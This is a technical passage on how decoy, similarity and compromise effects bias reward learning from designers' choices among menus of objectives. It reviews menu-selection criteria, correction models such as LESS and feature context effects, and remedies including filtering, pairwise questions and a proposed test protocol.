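| Class | Options the robot assumed | Best option considered by the person? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | only some of hers | yes | 0.04 |
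| A2 | all of hers and more | yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | some of hers and some others | yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | all of hers and more | no | 0.228 |
| B3 | some of hers and some others | no | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors did not change what the robot did. In B3, however, the person's pick can be the worst of the options the robot considers, and the robot then infers the opposite of what she wants. The B3 average is imprecise because a single case with a regret of 24.7 accounts for about half of it.

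The equal and opposite figures for A1 and A2 illustrate a theorem. Suppose the person would make the same pick from either of two sets, X and Y. If assuming X when she chose from Y gives the robot a certain regret, then assuming Y when she chose from X gives it exactly the negative of that regret. If both mistakes are equally likely, the expected regret is zero.

Freedman and colleagues also tested a more natural mistake. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to hear "goal" as "end". The robot assumed that she had also considered a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. The route she chose was long and crossed lava, so the robot misjudged what she cared about. The regret was 0.666, and the robot was less certain than it should have been.

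Context effects pose a different problem, because the learner has the menu but no information about how the options influenced each other. The symmetry theorem does not apply here, since it requires the person to make the same choice from both sets and a context effect changes the choice.

The two problems can still look alike in the data. If a decoy made an otherwise indifferent designer overlook the brisk objective a fifth of the time, the careful objective's relative share would be 0.60, the same as in the registered report. A designer who skims a menu of five may also miss the best candidate, which would be a B2 error even though the learner listed every option correctly.

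### Which menus does the software choose?

Menus reach the designer because some procedure selected them, and that procedure could make context effects more or less common. Mindermann and colleagues select the menu $M$ with the highest mutual information between the true reward $r$ and the designer's pick $w$:

$$I(r; w \mid M) = H(w \mid M) - \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[H(w \mid M, r)\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 for a certain outcome and 0.69 nats for a fair coin flip. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the true reward. The criterion is still used, for example by Merker and colleagues to choose their pairs of robot paths.

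At first, this criterion steers the software away from menus where the designer is nearly indifferent between the options, which are the menus where decoys influence her most. If she would split 50:50 under every hypothesis, both terms are 0.69 and the menu scores zero. If she would pick one option 90% of the time under one hypothesis and 10% under another, the first term is still 0.69 because the learner is just as unsure of her answer, but the second falls to 0.33 and the menu scores 0.37.

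This protection weakens as the learner closes in on the answer. When little uncertainty remains, the score is approximately

$$I \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, p(1-p)\, \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

where $p$ is the probability of picking the first of two options and $\theta$ is the log-odds. For a given amount of uncertainty about $\theta$, this is highest when $p$ is one half. Suppose the learner has narrowed the log-odds on each of two menus to a pair of values 0.4 apart. A menu on which the designer is nearly indifferent then scores 0.0050, and one on which she leans about 88:12 scores 0.0021. So the software drifts towards near-indifference just when it is refining the trade-offs that a decoy can most easily distort.

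The criterion also affects which options appear together. Suppose the designer's true reward is equally likely to be speed plus twice safety or twice speed plus safety, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The menu already has the careful and brisk objectives.

| Third option (speed, safety) | Score of the menu, in nats |
|---|---|
| None | 0.111 |
| Decoy (3, 5) | 0.110 |
| Near-copy (4.1, 5.9) | 0.096 |
| Extreme option (2, 8) | 0.248 |

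The decoy and the near-copy lower the score slightly because they attract picks that reveal little about which reward is true. The extreme option more than doubles the score. Software that follows this criterion would therefore tend to avoid the conditions for decoy and similarity effects but create the conditions for the compromise effect. On this menu, that does little harm because extra picks of the middle option support both hypotheses equally. A compromise effect with a relative share of 0.54 would reduce the expected evidence per answer by only about 4%.

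Decoys and near-copies can still end up on the menu. Mindermann and colleagues' algorithm draws the first option at random, then keeps adding whichever option gives the highest score until the menu is full. It never removes an option, and it keeps adding options even when the next one lowers the score. If the candidates are five versions of one idea written by a language model, the algorithm has to fill the menu with near-copies.

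The software also cannot recognise a decoy until it has learned what the designer values. Mindermann and colleagues allowed both positive and negative weights, so at the start the learner could not tell whether the designer wanted more or less of a feature. This hardly matters in their flight shop, because the chance that one random flight is worse than another on all 20 features is about one in a million. It matters more when a designer judges candidates on two or three scores.

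A decoy can be the most useful addition to a menu. Suppose the learner expects the designer to pick the careful and brisk objectives equally often, but doesn't know whether she minds noise. A third candidate makes the robot as fast and safe as the careful one, but noisy, and the learner thinks it equally likely that the noise takes nothing or 4 points off the candidate's value to her. Adding this candidate raises the menu's score from zero to 0.062. It is a decoy that favours the careful objective if she minds noise, and a copy that takes support from that objective if she doesn't. Either way, a question about noise can distort what the learner infers about speed and safety. A menu of only the quiet and noisy versions would score higher, at 0.090, but software that must fill three places would never offer it.

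## How can the bias be prevented or corrected?

The builder of a reward learner can redesign the menu so that the options influence each other less, or change the learner's model of choice to account for that influence. Redesigning the menu is the safer place to start because it doesn't require estimating how susceptible the particular designer is. Both approaches treat the menu's effect on the designer's choice as a bias, but sometimes she can learn something about what she wants from seeing a new option.

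### Removing decoys and near-copies

The simplest remedy for the decoy effect is to remove decoys before the designer sees them. The software runs each candidate objective in the training environment, scores the behaviour, and removes any candidate that another beats on every score. The evidence for this remedy is as good as the evidence for the effect, because a decoy can't influence a designer who never sees it. Removing decoys also loses almost no information, since choosing one would reveal little about what the designer wants.

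The filter works only on scores for which it is known whether higher or lower is better. Deleting the noisy robot would be a mistake without first finding out whether the designer minds noise. The software can find out by offering the designer a menu of just the quiet and noisy versions, and filter afterwards. The filter will also miss a candidate that is worse in a way no score measures, such as a robot that brakes hard enough to damage parcels.

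Merging near-identical candidates deals with the similarity effect. The software should compare the behaviour the candidates produce, not their weights, because quite different weights can lead a program to buy the same flight. Merging loses information only if the learner has to distinguish between close options, such as a preferred speed of 4 or 4.1. In that case, it has to show the designer those two on a separate menu.

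Neither filter affects the compromise effect, because an extreme option isn't inferior to the others and is often the most informative option the software could add.

### Asking in pairs

Showing the designer only two objectives at a time prevents all three effects within a question, because a pair has no decoy, no middle option and no third option to split support. This remedy is easy to adopt because many reward-learning systems already use pairwise comparisons.

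Whether a pair provides less information than a larger menu depends on how reliable the designer is. One pick from two options provides at most 0.69 nats, and one pick from five at most 1.61, so a perfectly reliable designer might have to answer more than twice as many questions if each offers two options instead of five. With a noisier designer, the best pair can provide more information than a larger menu. In the example where the designer weights either speed or safety double, the menu of the brisk, careful and extreme objectives provides 0.248 nats of expected information. The brisk and extreme objectives alone provide 0.328, because picking the careful objective, the middle option, gives no evidence about which weight is larger.

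Even when a designer compares only two objectives at a time, options from earlier questions can still influence the choice. Simonson and Tversky's participants chose between two options at a time, yet earlier offers changed what they would pay for computer memory. Shuffling the questions so that the same trade-off doesn't come up several times in a row should at least stop earlier questions from always biasing the answers in the same direction.

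Near-copies also cause errors when compared in pairs, because people choose between them more decisively than their scores imply. Bakshi and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving related chatbots their own multipliers. On held-out votes between related chatbots, the uncorrected model's log-odds were about 9% too close to even, and the correction roughly halved that error. When they applied the same correction, unchanged, to newer chatbots, the results were too uncertain to establish whether it improved predicted win rates. Similarly, a multiplier taken from one set of objectives might not improve a learner's inferences about another.

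Mindermann and colleagues suggested letting the designer set a weight with a slider while she watches the behaviour change. This removes the separate options. But a slider has two ends and a middle, so it might encourage her to compromise.

### Balancing and ordering what remains

When a menu needs a third option, the software can ask the question twice, once with a decoy that favours the careful objective and once with a decoy that favours the brisk one. The shifts the two decoys cause nearly cancel, even when the preference is strong. With average decoys, a 90:10 preference would look like 89:11.

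Balancing the menus also works for the other effects. An extremely careful option on one menu can offset an extremely fast one (speed 8, safety 2) on the next, and a copy of one objective can offset a copy of the other. Balancing is especially useful for the compromise effect, which reverses in some people, because the shifts cancel in either direction.

This method loses little information if both questions were worth asking anyway. For an indifferent designer, a decoy that moves her picks to 60:40 reduces the information in each pick by about 4%, and if another 6% of picks go to the decoy, the total loss is about 10%. The weakness is that the two added options must be equally influential. If one shifts the log-odds by 0.6 and the other by only 0.2, an indifferent designer still appears to have a 55:45 preference.

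Randomising the order of the options loses no information and stops a favoured position from always helping the same objective. The decoy effect remains, since Hasan and colleagues found an average relative share of 0.60 across all six orders. Bakshi and colleagues point out that randomising also doesn't fully remove the effect of careless picks based on position. Suppose a designer prefers the careful objective to the brisk one by 2 to 1 but picks a position at random one time in five. If a third option attracts 10% of her deliberate picks, her observed odds are 1.8 to 1. If it attracts 70%, they are 1.5 to 1. The odds change with the menu even though the options don't influence each other.

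Giving the designer time to revise her choice is the remedy with the most specific support. Revision time weakened the decoy effect among Gaudeul and Crosetto's petrol buyers when one option was the better buy, so the learner should record the designer's final pick rather than her first. Extra time loses no information, but it may strengthen the compromise effect, which develops late in a decision. Menus with extreme options therefore still need to be balanced when the designer takes her time.

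### Discounting options that resemble each other

If near-copies have to stay on the menu, the learner can change its model of choice. The LESS model, which Bobu and colleagues proposed for robot paths, divides each option's appeal by how crowded its neighbourhood is. It adapts a rule by Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer in which a person first chooses an attribute and then an option that has it. For a finite menu, the formula is

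$$P(a \mid M) = \frac{\exp(\beta V_r(a)) / D_M(a)}{\sum_{b \in M} \exp(\beta V_r(b)) / D_M(b)}, \qquad D_M(a) = \sum_{b \in M} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(a)-\phi(b)\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\phi(a)$ is the list of option $a$'s scores, and $D_M(a)$ is the sum of $a$'s similarities to every option on the menu, including itself. An identical option adds 1, and a very different one adds almost nothing. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how close two options must be to count as similar.

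Suppose a menu contains the brisk objective and three near-copies of the careful one, with speed and safety of 3.9 and 6.1, 4 and 6, and 4.1 and 5.9. The designer values speed and safety equally, so all four are worth the same to her, and the Boltzmann model gives each a 25% chance of being picked. With a bandwidth of 1, each careful objective has a density of about 3 and the brisk one a density of about 1. LESS gives the brisk objective 48% and divides the rest among the copies, which is close to the even split expected if the designer sees two kinds of robot. In the earlier example, a single pick of either kind would give a learner using LESS the correct 70% confidence if the copies were identical and the brisk objective had nothing in common with them.

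The result depends on the bandwidth. At 0.05 the model treats the four options as unrelated, at 10 it treats them as equally similar, and both settings return the brisk objective to 25%. Bobu and colleagues choose the bandwidth that best fits the spread of available paths. Their criterion as printed includes each path's similarity to itself, so it grows without limit as the bandwidth shrinks to zero. A practical version has to leave that term out. A menu of four options also provides very little data for estimating a bandwidth.

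Bobu and colleagues tested whether LESS improves inference by simulating people who guided a robot past two objects, some choosing paths by LESS and others by the Boltzmann model. They generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each kind of person, covering eight true objectives. The learner gave the true objective more probability when it used the same model as the person, whether that was LESS or Boltzmann. So LESS is not a safe default, because it does worse than the Boltzmann model if people don't group similar options.

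LESS kept its advantage in a harder test, in which the simulated people also grouped paths by a feature the learner couldn't see. The team cautioned that if hidden features made every option look distinct to a person, her choices would approach the Boltzmann model and LESS would be the wrong correction.

Twelve people then physically guided a robot arm carrying a mug. The learner compared each demonstration with random samples of alternative paths, and the researchers measured how much its conclusions varied from sample to sample. In a task that involved avoiding a laptop, LESS was more consistent than the Boltzmann model with samples of up to 100 paths, and the two were equally consistent with 300 or more. When the learner pooled all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. The participants' true rewards were unknown, so these results do not show which model was more accurate.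 A learner with a written menu knows every option and does not need to sample them, so LESS's advantage with small samples would not carry over.

LESS also gets decoys backwards. The odds of the target over the competitor are

$$\frac{P(T \mid M)}{P(C \mid M)} = \exp\big(\beta\,[V_r(T) - V_r(C)]\big) \times \frac{D_M(C)}{D_M(T)}$$

Any new option that is closer to the target than to the competitor raises the target's density more, which lowers the odds LESS predicts for the target over the competitor. LESS has no term for one option being better than a neighbour. For the decoy with speed 3 and safety 5, and a bandwidth of 1, it predicts that an indifferent designer will give the target a relative share of 43%. If she gives it 60%, a LESS learner infers that she prefers it by 67:33, a larger error than the 60:40 a context-blind learner would infer. Near-copies and decoys therefore need different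 corrections, and a learner that can't distinguish them may do better applying neither correction.

### Letting options change each other's value

More flexible models let one option raise or lower the value of another. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, derive one by writing an option's value on a menu as a sum. The first term is the option's own value, the next terms are the influence of each other option, then come the influences of each pair of other options, and so on. Keeping only the first term gives the Luce choice rule. Keeping the influence of single options as well gives their context-dependent model:

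$$P(x \mid M) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_{z \in M \setminus x} u_{xz}\big)}{\sum_{y \in M} \exp\big(\sum_{z \in M \setminus y} u_{yz}\big)}$$

The number $u_{xz}$ is what option $z$ contributes to option $x$, and it also includes the options' own values. A decoy $D$ shifts the log-odds of the target $T$ over the competitor $C$ by $u_{TD} - u_{CD}$, which can be positive or negative, so the model can represent all three effects.

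Seshadri and colleagues applied the model to two travel surveys from the San Francisco Bay Area, with 5,029 choices about commuting and 3,157 about shopping trips. A statistical test strongly rejected independence of irrelevant alternatives. The model predicted the held-out fifth of the choices better than the Luce choice rule did, and better than mixture models in which each person follows that rule. The comparison with mixture models matters more here because the surveys pool many travellers.

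Neural networks can learn such context effects from the options' features. *Learning Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2019) describes two designs. The first scores each option against every other option and combines the scores, while the second summarizes the menu and scores each option against the summary. In the paper's illustration of the first design, option a outscores option b by 1.1 to 0.8 when the third option is c, but loses by 0.7 to 0.9 when the third option is d. These networks can represent almost any context effect, but they need far more data than one designer will supply.

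A smaller model may suit objectives better. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, let the menu's average scores change how much each score matters:

$$P(i \mid M) = \frac{\exp\big((b + A\bar{x}_M) \cdot x_i\big)}{\sum_{j \in M} \exp\big((b + A\bar{x}_M) \cdot x_j\big)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the list of option $i$'s scores, $\bar{x}_M$ is the average over the menu, and $b$ holds the base weights. Each entry of the table $A$ gives the effect of one average on one weight. If every entry of $A$ is zero, the model reduces to the Luce choice rule.

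Suppose each extra point in the menu's average speed adds 0.30 to the weight on speed, and likewise for safety. Adding the decoy to the careful and brisk objectives lowers the menu's average speed from 5 to 4.33 and leaves its average safety at 5. The weight on speed therefore falls, and the brisk objective's two-point lead in speed adds about 0.4 less to its log-odds, which matches the average decoy effect. But the same numbers also determine the predicted effect of every other third option.

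| Added option (speed, safety) | Relative share of the careful objective in the model | Typical result in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy (3, 5) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Near-copy (4.1, 5.9) | 0.59 | slightly below 0.50 |
| Extreme option (2, 8) | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The linear model gets the direction of the near-copy's effect wrong and greatly exaggerates the compromise effect. Tomlinson and Benson note the underlying conflict: positive entries on the diagonal of $A$ fit the decoy effect, but negative ones fit the similarity effect. A learner that calibrated this model on decoys and then used it on extreme options would overcorrect badly.

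The gains on real choices were mixed. The model fitted significantly better than the Luce choice rule in four of seven datasets from surveys and hotel bookings, and in all 13 social networks tested. To measure how well the model predicted held-out choices, the team ranked each menu's options by predicted probability and recorded the chosen option's position, from 0 for the top to 1 for the bottom.

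| Choices | Number | Luce choice rule | With context effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical cars, including electric | 4,654 | 0.294 | 0.266 |
| Hotel bookings | 276,593 | 0.386 | 0.380 |
| Sushi | 5,000 | 0.273 | 0.274 |

The sushi result is a warning because the model's 36 extra parameters significantly improve its fit to the data but not its predictions of new choices. The hotel data raise a different problem. People whose menus had more highly rated hotels booked more expensive ones, but a website may show such hotels to people who already want luxury. Tomlinson and Benson acknowledge that their findings are correlational. A reward learner has an advantage here because it composes the menus itself, by a known procedure.

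### What the answers can reveal

If a designer chooses the careful objective 60% of the time from menus that all include the same decoy, she may prefer it by 60:40, or she may be indifferent and show an average decoy effect. Collecting more answers from that menu can't show which explanation is correct.

Changing the menu can distinguish the two explanations. Without the decoy, the first predicts a 60:40 split and the second predicts 50:50, so each answer provides about 0.02 nats of evidence. Replacing it with a decoy that favours the brisk objective works better. The first explanation still predicts 60:40 for the careful objective, but the second predicts 40:60, so each answer provides 0.08 nats. To reach odds of 20 to 1, the learner would expect to need about 150 answers without a decoy and 37 with the replacement. Balanced decoys therefore cancel the shift and also let the learner estimate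 its size.

Seshadri and colleagues give general conditions for determining their model's parameters from data. If every menu has the same number of options, no amount of data is enough, so a learner that shows only pairs, or only menus of five, cannot fit the model without extra assumptions. Data from all possible menus of two different sizes are enough, provided at least one of those sizes is neither two nor the total number of candidates. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. With only three candidates, all the pairs plus the menu of three give five independent log-odds for five unknowns, which is just enough to determine them but leaves no way to check the model.

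The feature-based model needs fewer menus because it shares its parameters across options. With $d$ features, Tomlinson and Benson prove that the learner needs at least $d + 1$ menus whose average scores are affinely independent. For speed and safety, this means three menus whose averages don't fall on one straight line when plotted. Three such menus are enough if each also has three options that don't fall on a line. For example, the careful and brisk objectives could appear in three menus, one with each of two opposing decoys and one with an option that is worse than both objectives (speed 3, safety 3). The menu of the brisk, careful and extreme objectives would not qualify, because all three lie on a line.

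Even a learner that meets these conditions has to decide which menu's weights to treat as what the designer really wants. In the feature-based model, her weights change with the menu's averages, and $b$ is what they would be if the averages were zero. If she gives speed and safety a weight of 1 each when both average 5, then with the values of $A$ above, her weights become 0.7 and 1.3 on a menu that averages 4 for speed and 6 for safety. A delivery robot in the street has no menu, so the data cannot determine which weights it should use. Somebody has to choose a reference, such as menus of two or an average over balanced menus, and defend that choice.

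Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Ugander (2017), in *Comparison-Based Choices*, show that software can learn to predict a person's choices without learning what she prefers. They consider a person who always picks the option at the same position along a spectrum, such as the middle one of three. If she is choosing among five robots, numbered from the most careful to the fastest, the software can show her robots 1, 2 and 3, remove whichever one she picks, add the next robot, and repeat. After three questions only robots 1 and 5 remain, and she will never pick either from any menu of three. The software can then keep robot 1 on every menu, so that each of her choices is a comparison between the other two.

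Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, for $n$ options, on the order of $n \log n$ questions are enough to predict every later choice, as in ordinary sorting. Their result covers people who choose without error along a single dimension, and it excludes the decoy and similarity effects. It also doesn't give the robot an objective, because the software learns the order of the options along the spectrum and the designer's habit of choosing the middle, but not how fast she wants the robot to go.

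### How few answers are too few?

A learner that estimates context effects from one designer's answers can easily make its inference worse. With six candidates, the context-dependent model has 29 free parameters, compared with five for the Luce choice rule. With 100 candidates, it has 9,899. Seshadri and colleagues prove an upper limit on the model's expected squared error that is proportional to the number of parameters divided by the number of answers, so 20 answers would be far too few.

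The problem appears with a single extra parameter. The table gives the approximate root-mean-square error in log-odds for an indifferent designer, assuming an average decoy effect and excluding choices of the decoy.

| Menus and model | 20 answers | 200 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy on every menu, learner ignores it | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Decoy on half the menus, learner ignores it | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Decoy on half the menus, learner estimates its influence | 0.63 | 0.20 |
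| Half the decoys favour each objective | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| No decoys | 0.45 | 0.14 |

After 20 answers on the same menus, the learner that estimates the decoy's influence does worse than the one that ignores it. The first learner has to judge the designer's preference from the ten menus without a decoy, and random variation in ten answers causes more error than the decoy does in 20. The two approaches perform equally well at about 100 answers. Balancing the decoys works better than either approach from the start.

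Data from many designers would help, because the learner could start from the average effect and the spread around it. For a similar purpose, Seshadri and colleagues, as well as Tomlinson and Benson, use penalties that pull poorly supported estimates towards zero. Since people differ even in the direction of the compromise effect, the starting estimate for that effect should be close to zero and very uncertain.

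### Training the designer

A builder could keep the model as it is and instead try to get people to choose the way it assumes they do. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using pairs of short paths in a delivery game. A preference model can assume that people judge a path by the reward it collects or by its regret, which is how far its moves fall short of the best ones available. The two measures can favour different paths, for example when one path picks up a coin while the other heads straight for a much larger prize. The team taught participants the game's reward function, then tried to steer their judgements towards one measure or the other.

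Showing participants the relevant number for each path, or teaching them to calculate it, made their choices fit the intended model better. The learned reward improved less consistently. Training people to use regret led to reward functions that produced near-optimal behaviour more often, but training them to use collected reward did not, even though their choices fitted the model better. Changing only the wording of the question helped for some models and settings.

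In practice, training would have to carry over to a task whose true reward nobody can teach. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people in the delivery game and tested them in a space-themed one, the training carried over for collected reward but not for regret. They suspect fatigue was the cause, because regret is harder to work out and participants also had to learn a second game.

This research concerns what people judge, and every question had two options, so it provides no direct evidence that training reduces context effects. Similar training for menus might teach designers to rate each candidate separately before choosing, but it could also change what a designer wants instead of making her answers clearer. Nobody could tell which had happened, because there would be no known objective to compare her answers with. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching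 participants the true reward, so they could check the learned reward against it.

Showing scores also has a drawback, because they make a decoy easier to recognise, but they made Muslimani and colleagues' participants more reliable, equivalent to a fourfold rise in $\beta$. If a decoy still shifts the log-odds by 0.4, that rise cuts the resulting error in reward to a quarter. Showing scores on a filtered menu is therefore probably better than showing videos on an unfiltered one.

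### Directing attention

In the model by Merker and colleagues, with its separate $\beta$ for each feature, the probability of choosing path $a$ over path $b$ is

$$P(a \mid \{a, b\}) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_l \beta_l w_l \phi_l(a)\big)}{\exp\big(\sum_l \beta_l w_l \phi_l(a)\big) + \exp\big(\sum_l \beta_l w_l \phi_l(b)\big)}$$

where $w_l$ is the true weight on feature $l$, $\phi_l$ is a path's score on it, and $\beta_l$ is the person's attention to it. The robot begins with demonstrations, works out which features the person seems to have neglected, and discards what the demonstrations implied about those. It then asks about them, telling the person what to look at.

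In simulation, discarding the misleading evidence improved the reward of the robot's choices by 13% on average after five questions, and by 31% in the best case. In the 12-person user study, this step also improved the learned reward and made the instructions more effective. The instructions made the questions feel easier.

Telling the designer what to look at might reduce context effects by keeping her attention steady from one menu to the next. If $\beta_l$ depended on the menu's average scores, the formula would behave much like Tomlinson and Benson's model, in which the menu changes how much each feature matters. In the extreme case, a designer who considers only safety has no trade-off to make, so a decoy or a middle option would have little effect on her choice.

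Unfortunately, her answer then doesn't reveal the trade-off either, since Alice could say that she dislikes red-eyes without saying how many dollars she would pay to avoid one. In Merker and colleagues' simulations, instructed questions helped early on, but their benefit levelled off or declined when only one feature needed attention, because the answers did not show how to balance it against the others. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature. Directed attention is therefore most useful for finding out whether a feature matters, which the software needs to know before it can filter decoys.

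### A protocol and a way to test it

These remedies fit together in the following order.

1. Ask about each feature separately, with two candidates that differ only in that feature, to learn which direction the designer prefers.
2. Run every candidate in the training environment. Drop any that another candidate beats on all the scores, and keep one from each group of near-copies.
3. Ask about trade-offs in pairs, choosing the pairs for expected information. Randomise left and right, and avoid consecutive questions about the same trade-off.
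4. If a question needs three options, ask it twice with opposing third options, several questions apart.
5. Let the designer change her answers until she submits the whole set, and show her any that conflict.
6. Infer the reward with the Boltzmann model, then repeat the inference with the log-odds of each answer from a three-option menu shifted by 0.4 in either direction. If the robot's planned behaviour changes, ask more pairs about that trade-off or let the designer decide the case directly.

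The last step checks whether the designer's susceptibility matters, rather than estimating it. It needs extra answers only if the check fails.

An experiment could test whether this protocol is needed and whether it helps. In the first part, 200 people who build or commission AI systems would choose among objectives for a delivery robot, with half seeing scores and half videos. Each would answer eight menus with decoys, eight with extreme options and eight with near-copies, balanced between the two main objectives. If the answers were independent, the 1,600 answers to decoy menus would give an 80% chance of detecting a relative share of about 0.535, or about 0.55 within each format. The comparison menus for near-copies should replace the copy with an unrelated option of equal appeal, as in Bakshi and colleagues' test with language models, so that careless picks aren't mistaken for a similarity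 effect.

In the second part, new participants would each answer 20 questions. One group would follow the protocol, and another would choose from menus of five that a language model had written. A context-blind learner would interpret both groups' answers. A third group would see the same menus of five, but the learner would use Tomlinson and Benson's model. A week later, everyone would rate robot behaviours in new streets, one at a time so that the test did not favour the group that had practised on pairs. The better method is the one whose inferred reward predicts those ratings more accurately.

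Half the participants in each group should work from a reward function that the experimenters teach them, as in the delivery game, so the team can also measure how much true reward each robot loses. The other half should use their own judgement, because with a taught reward the question has a right answer, which may weaken the decoys' effect. If the decoys had no detectable influence on people who watched videos, a builder who shows only videos could leave out the decoy filter. If the protocol predicted the later ratings no better than the menus of five, the extra questions would not be worth the designer's time.
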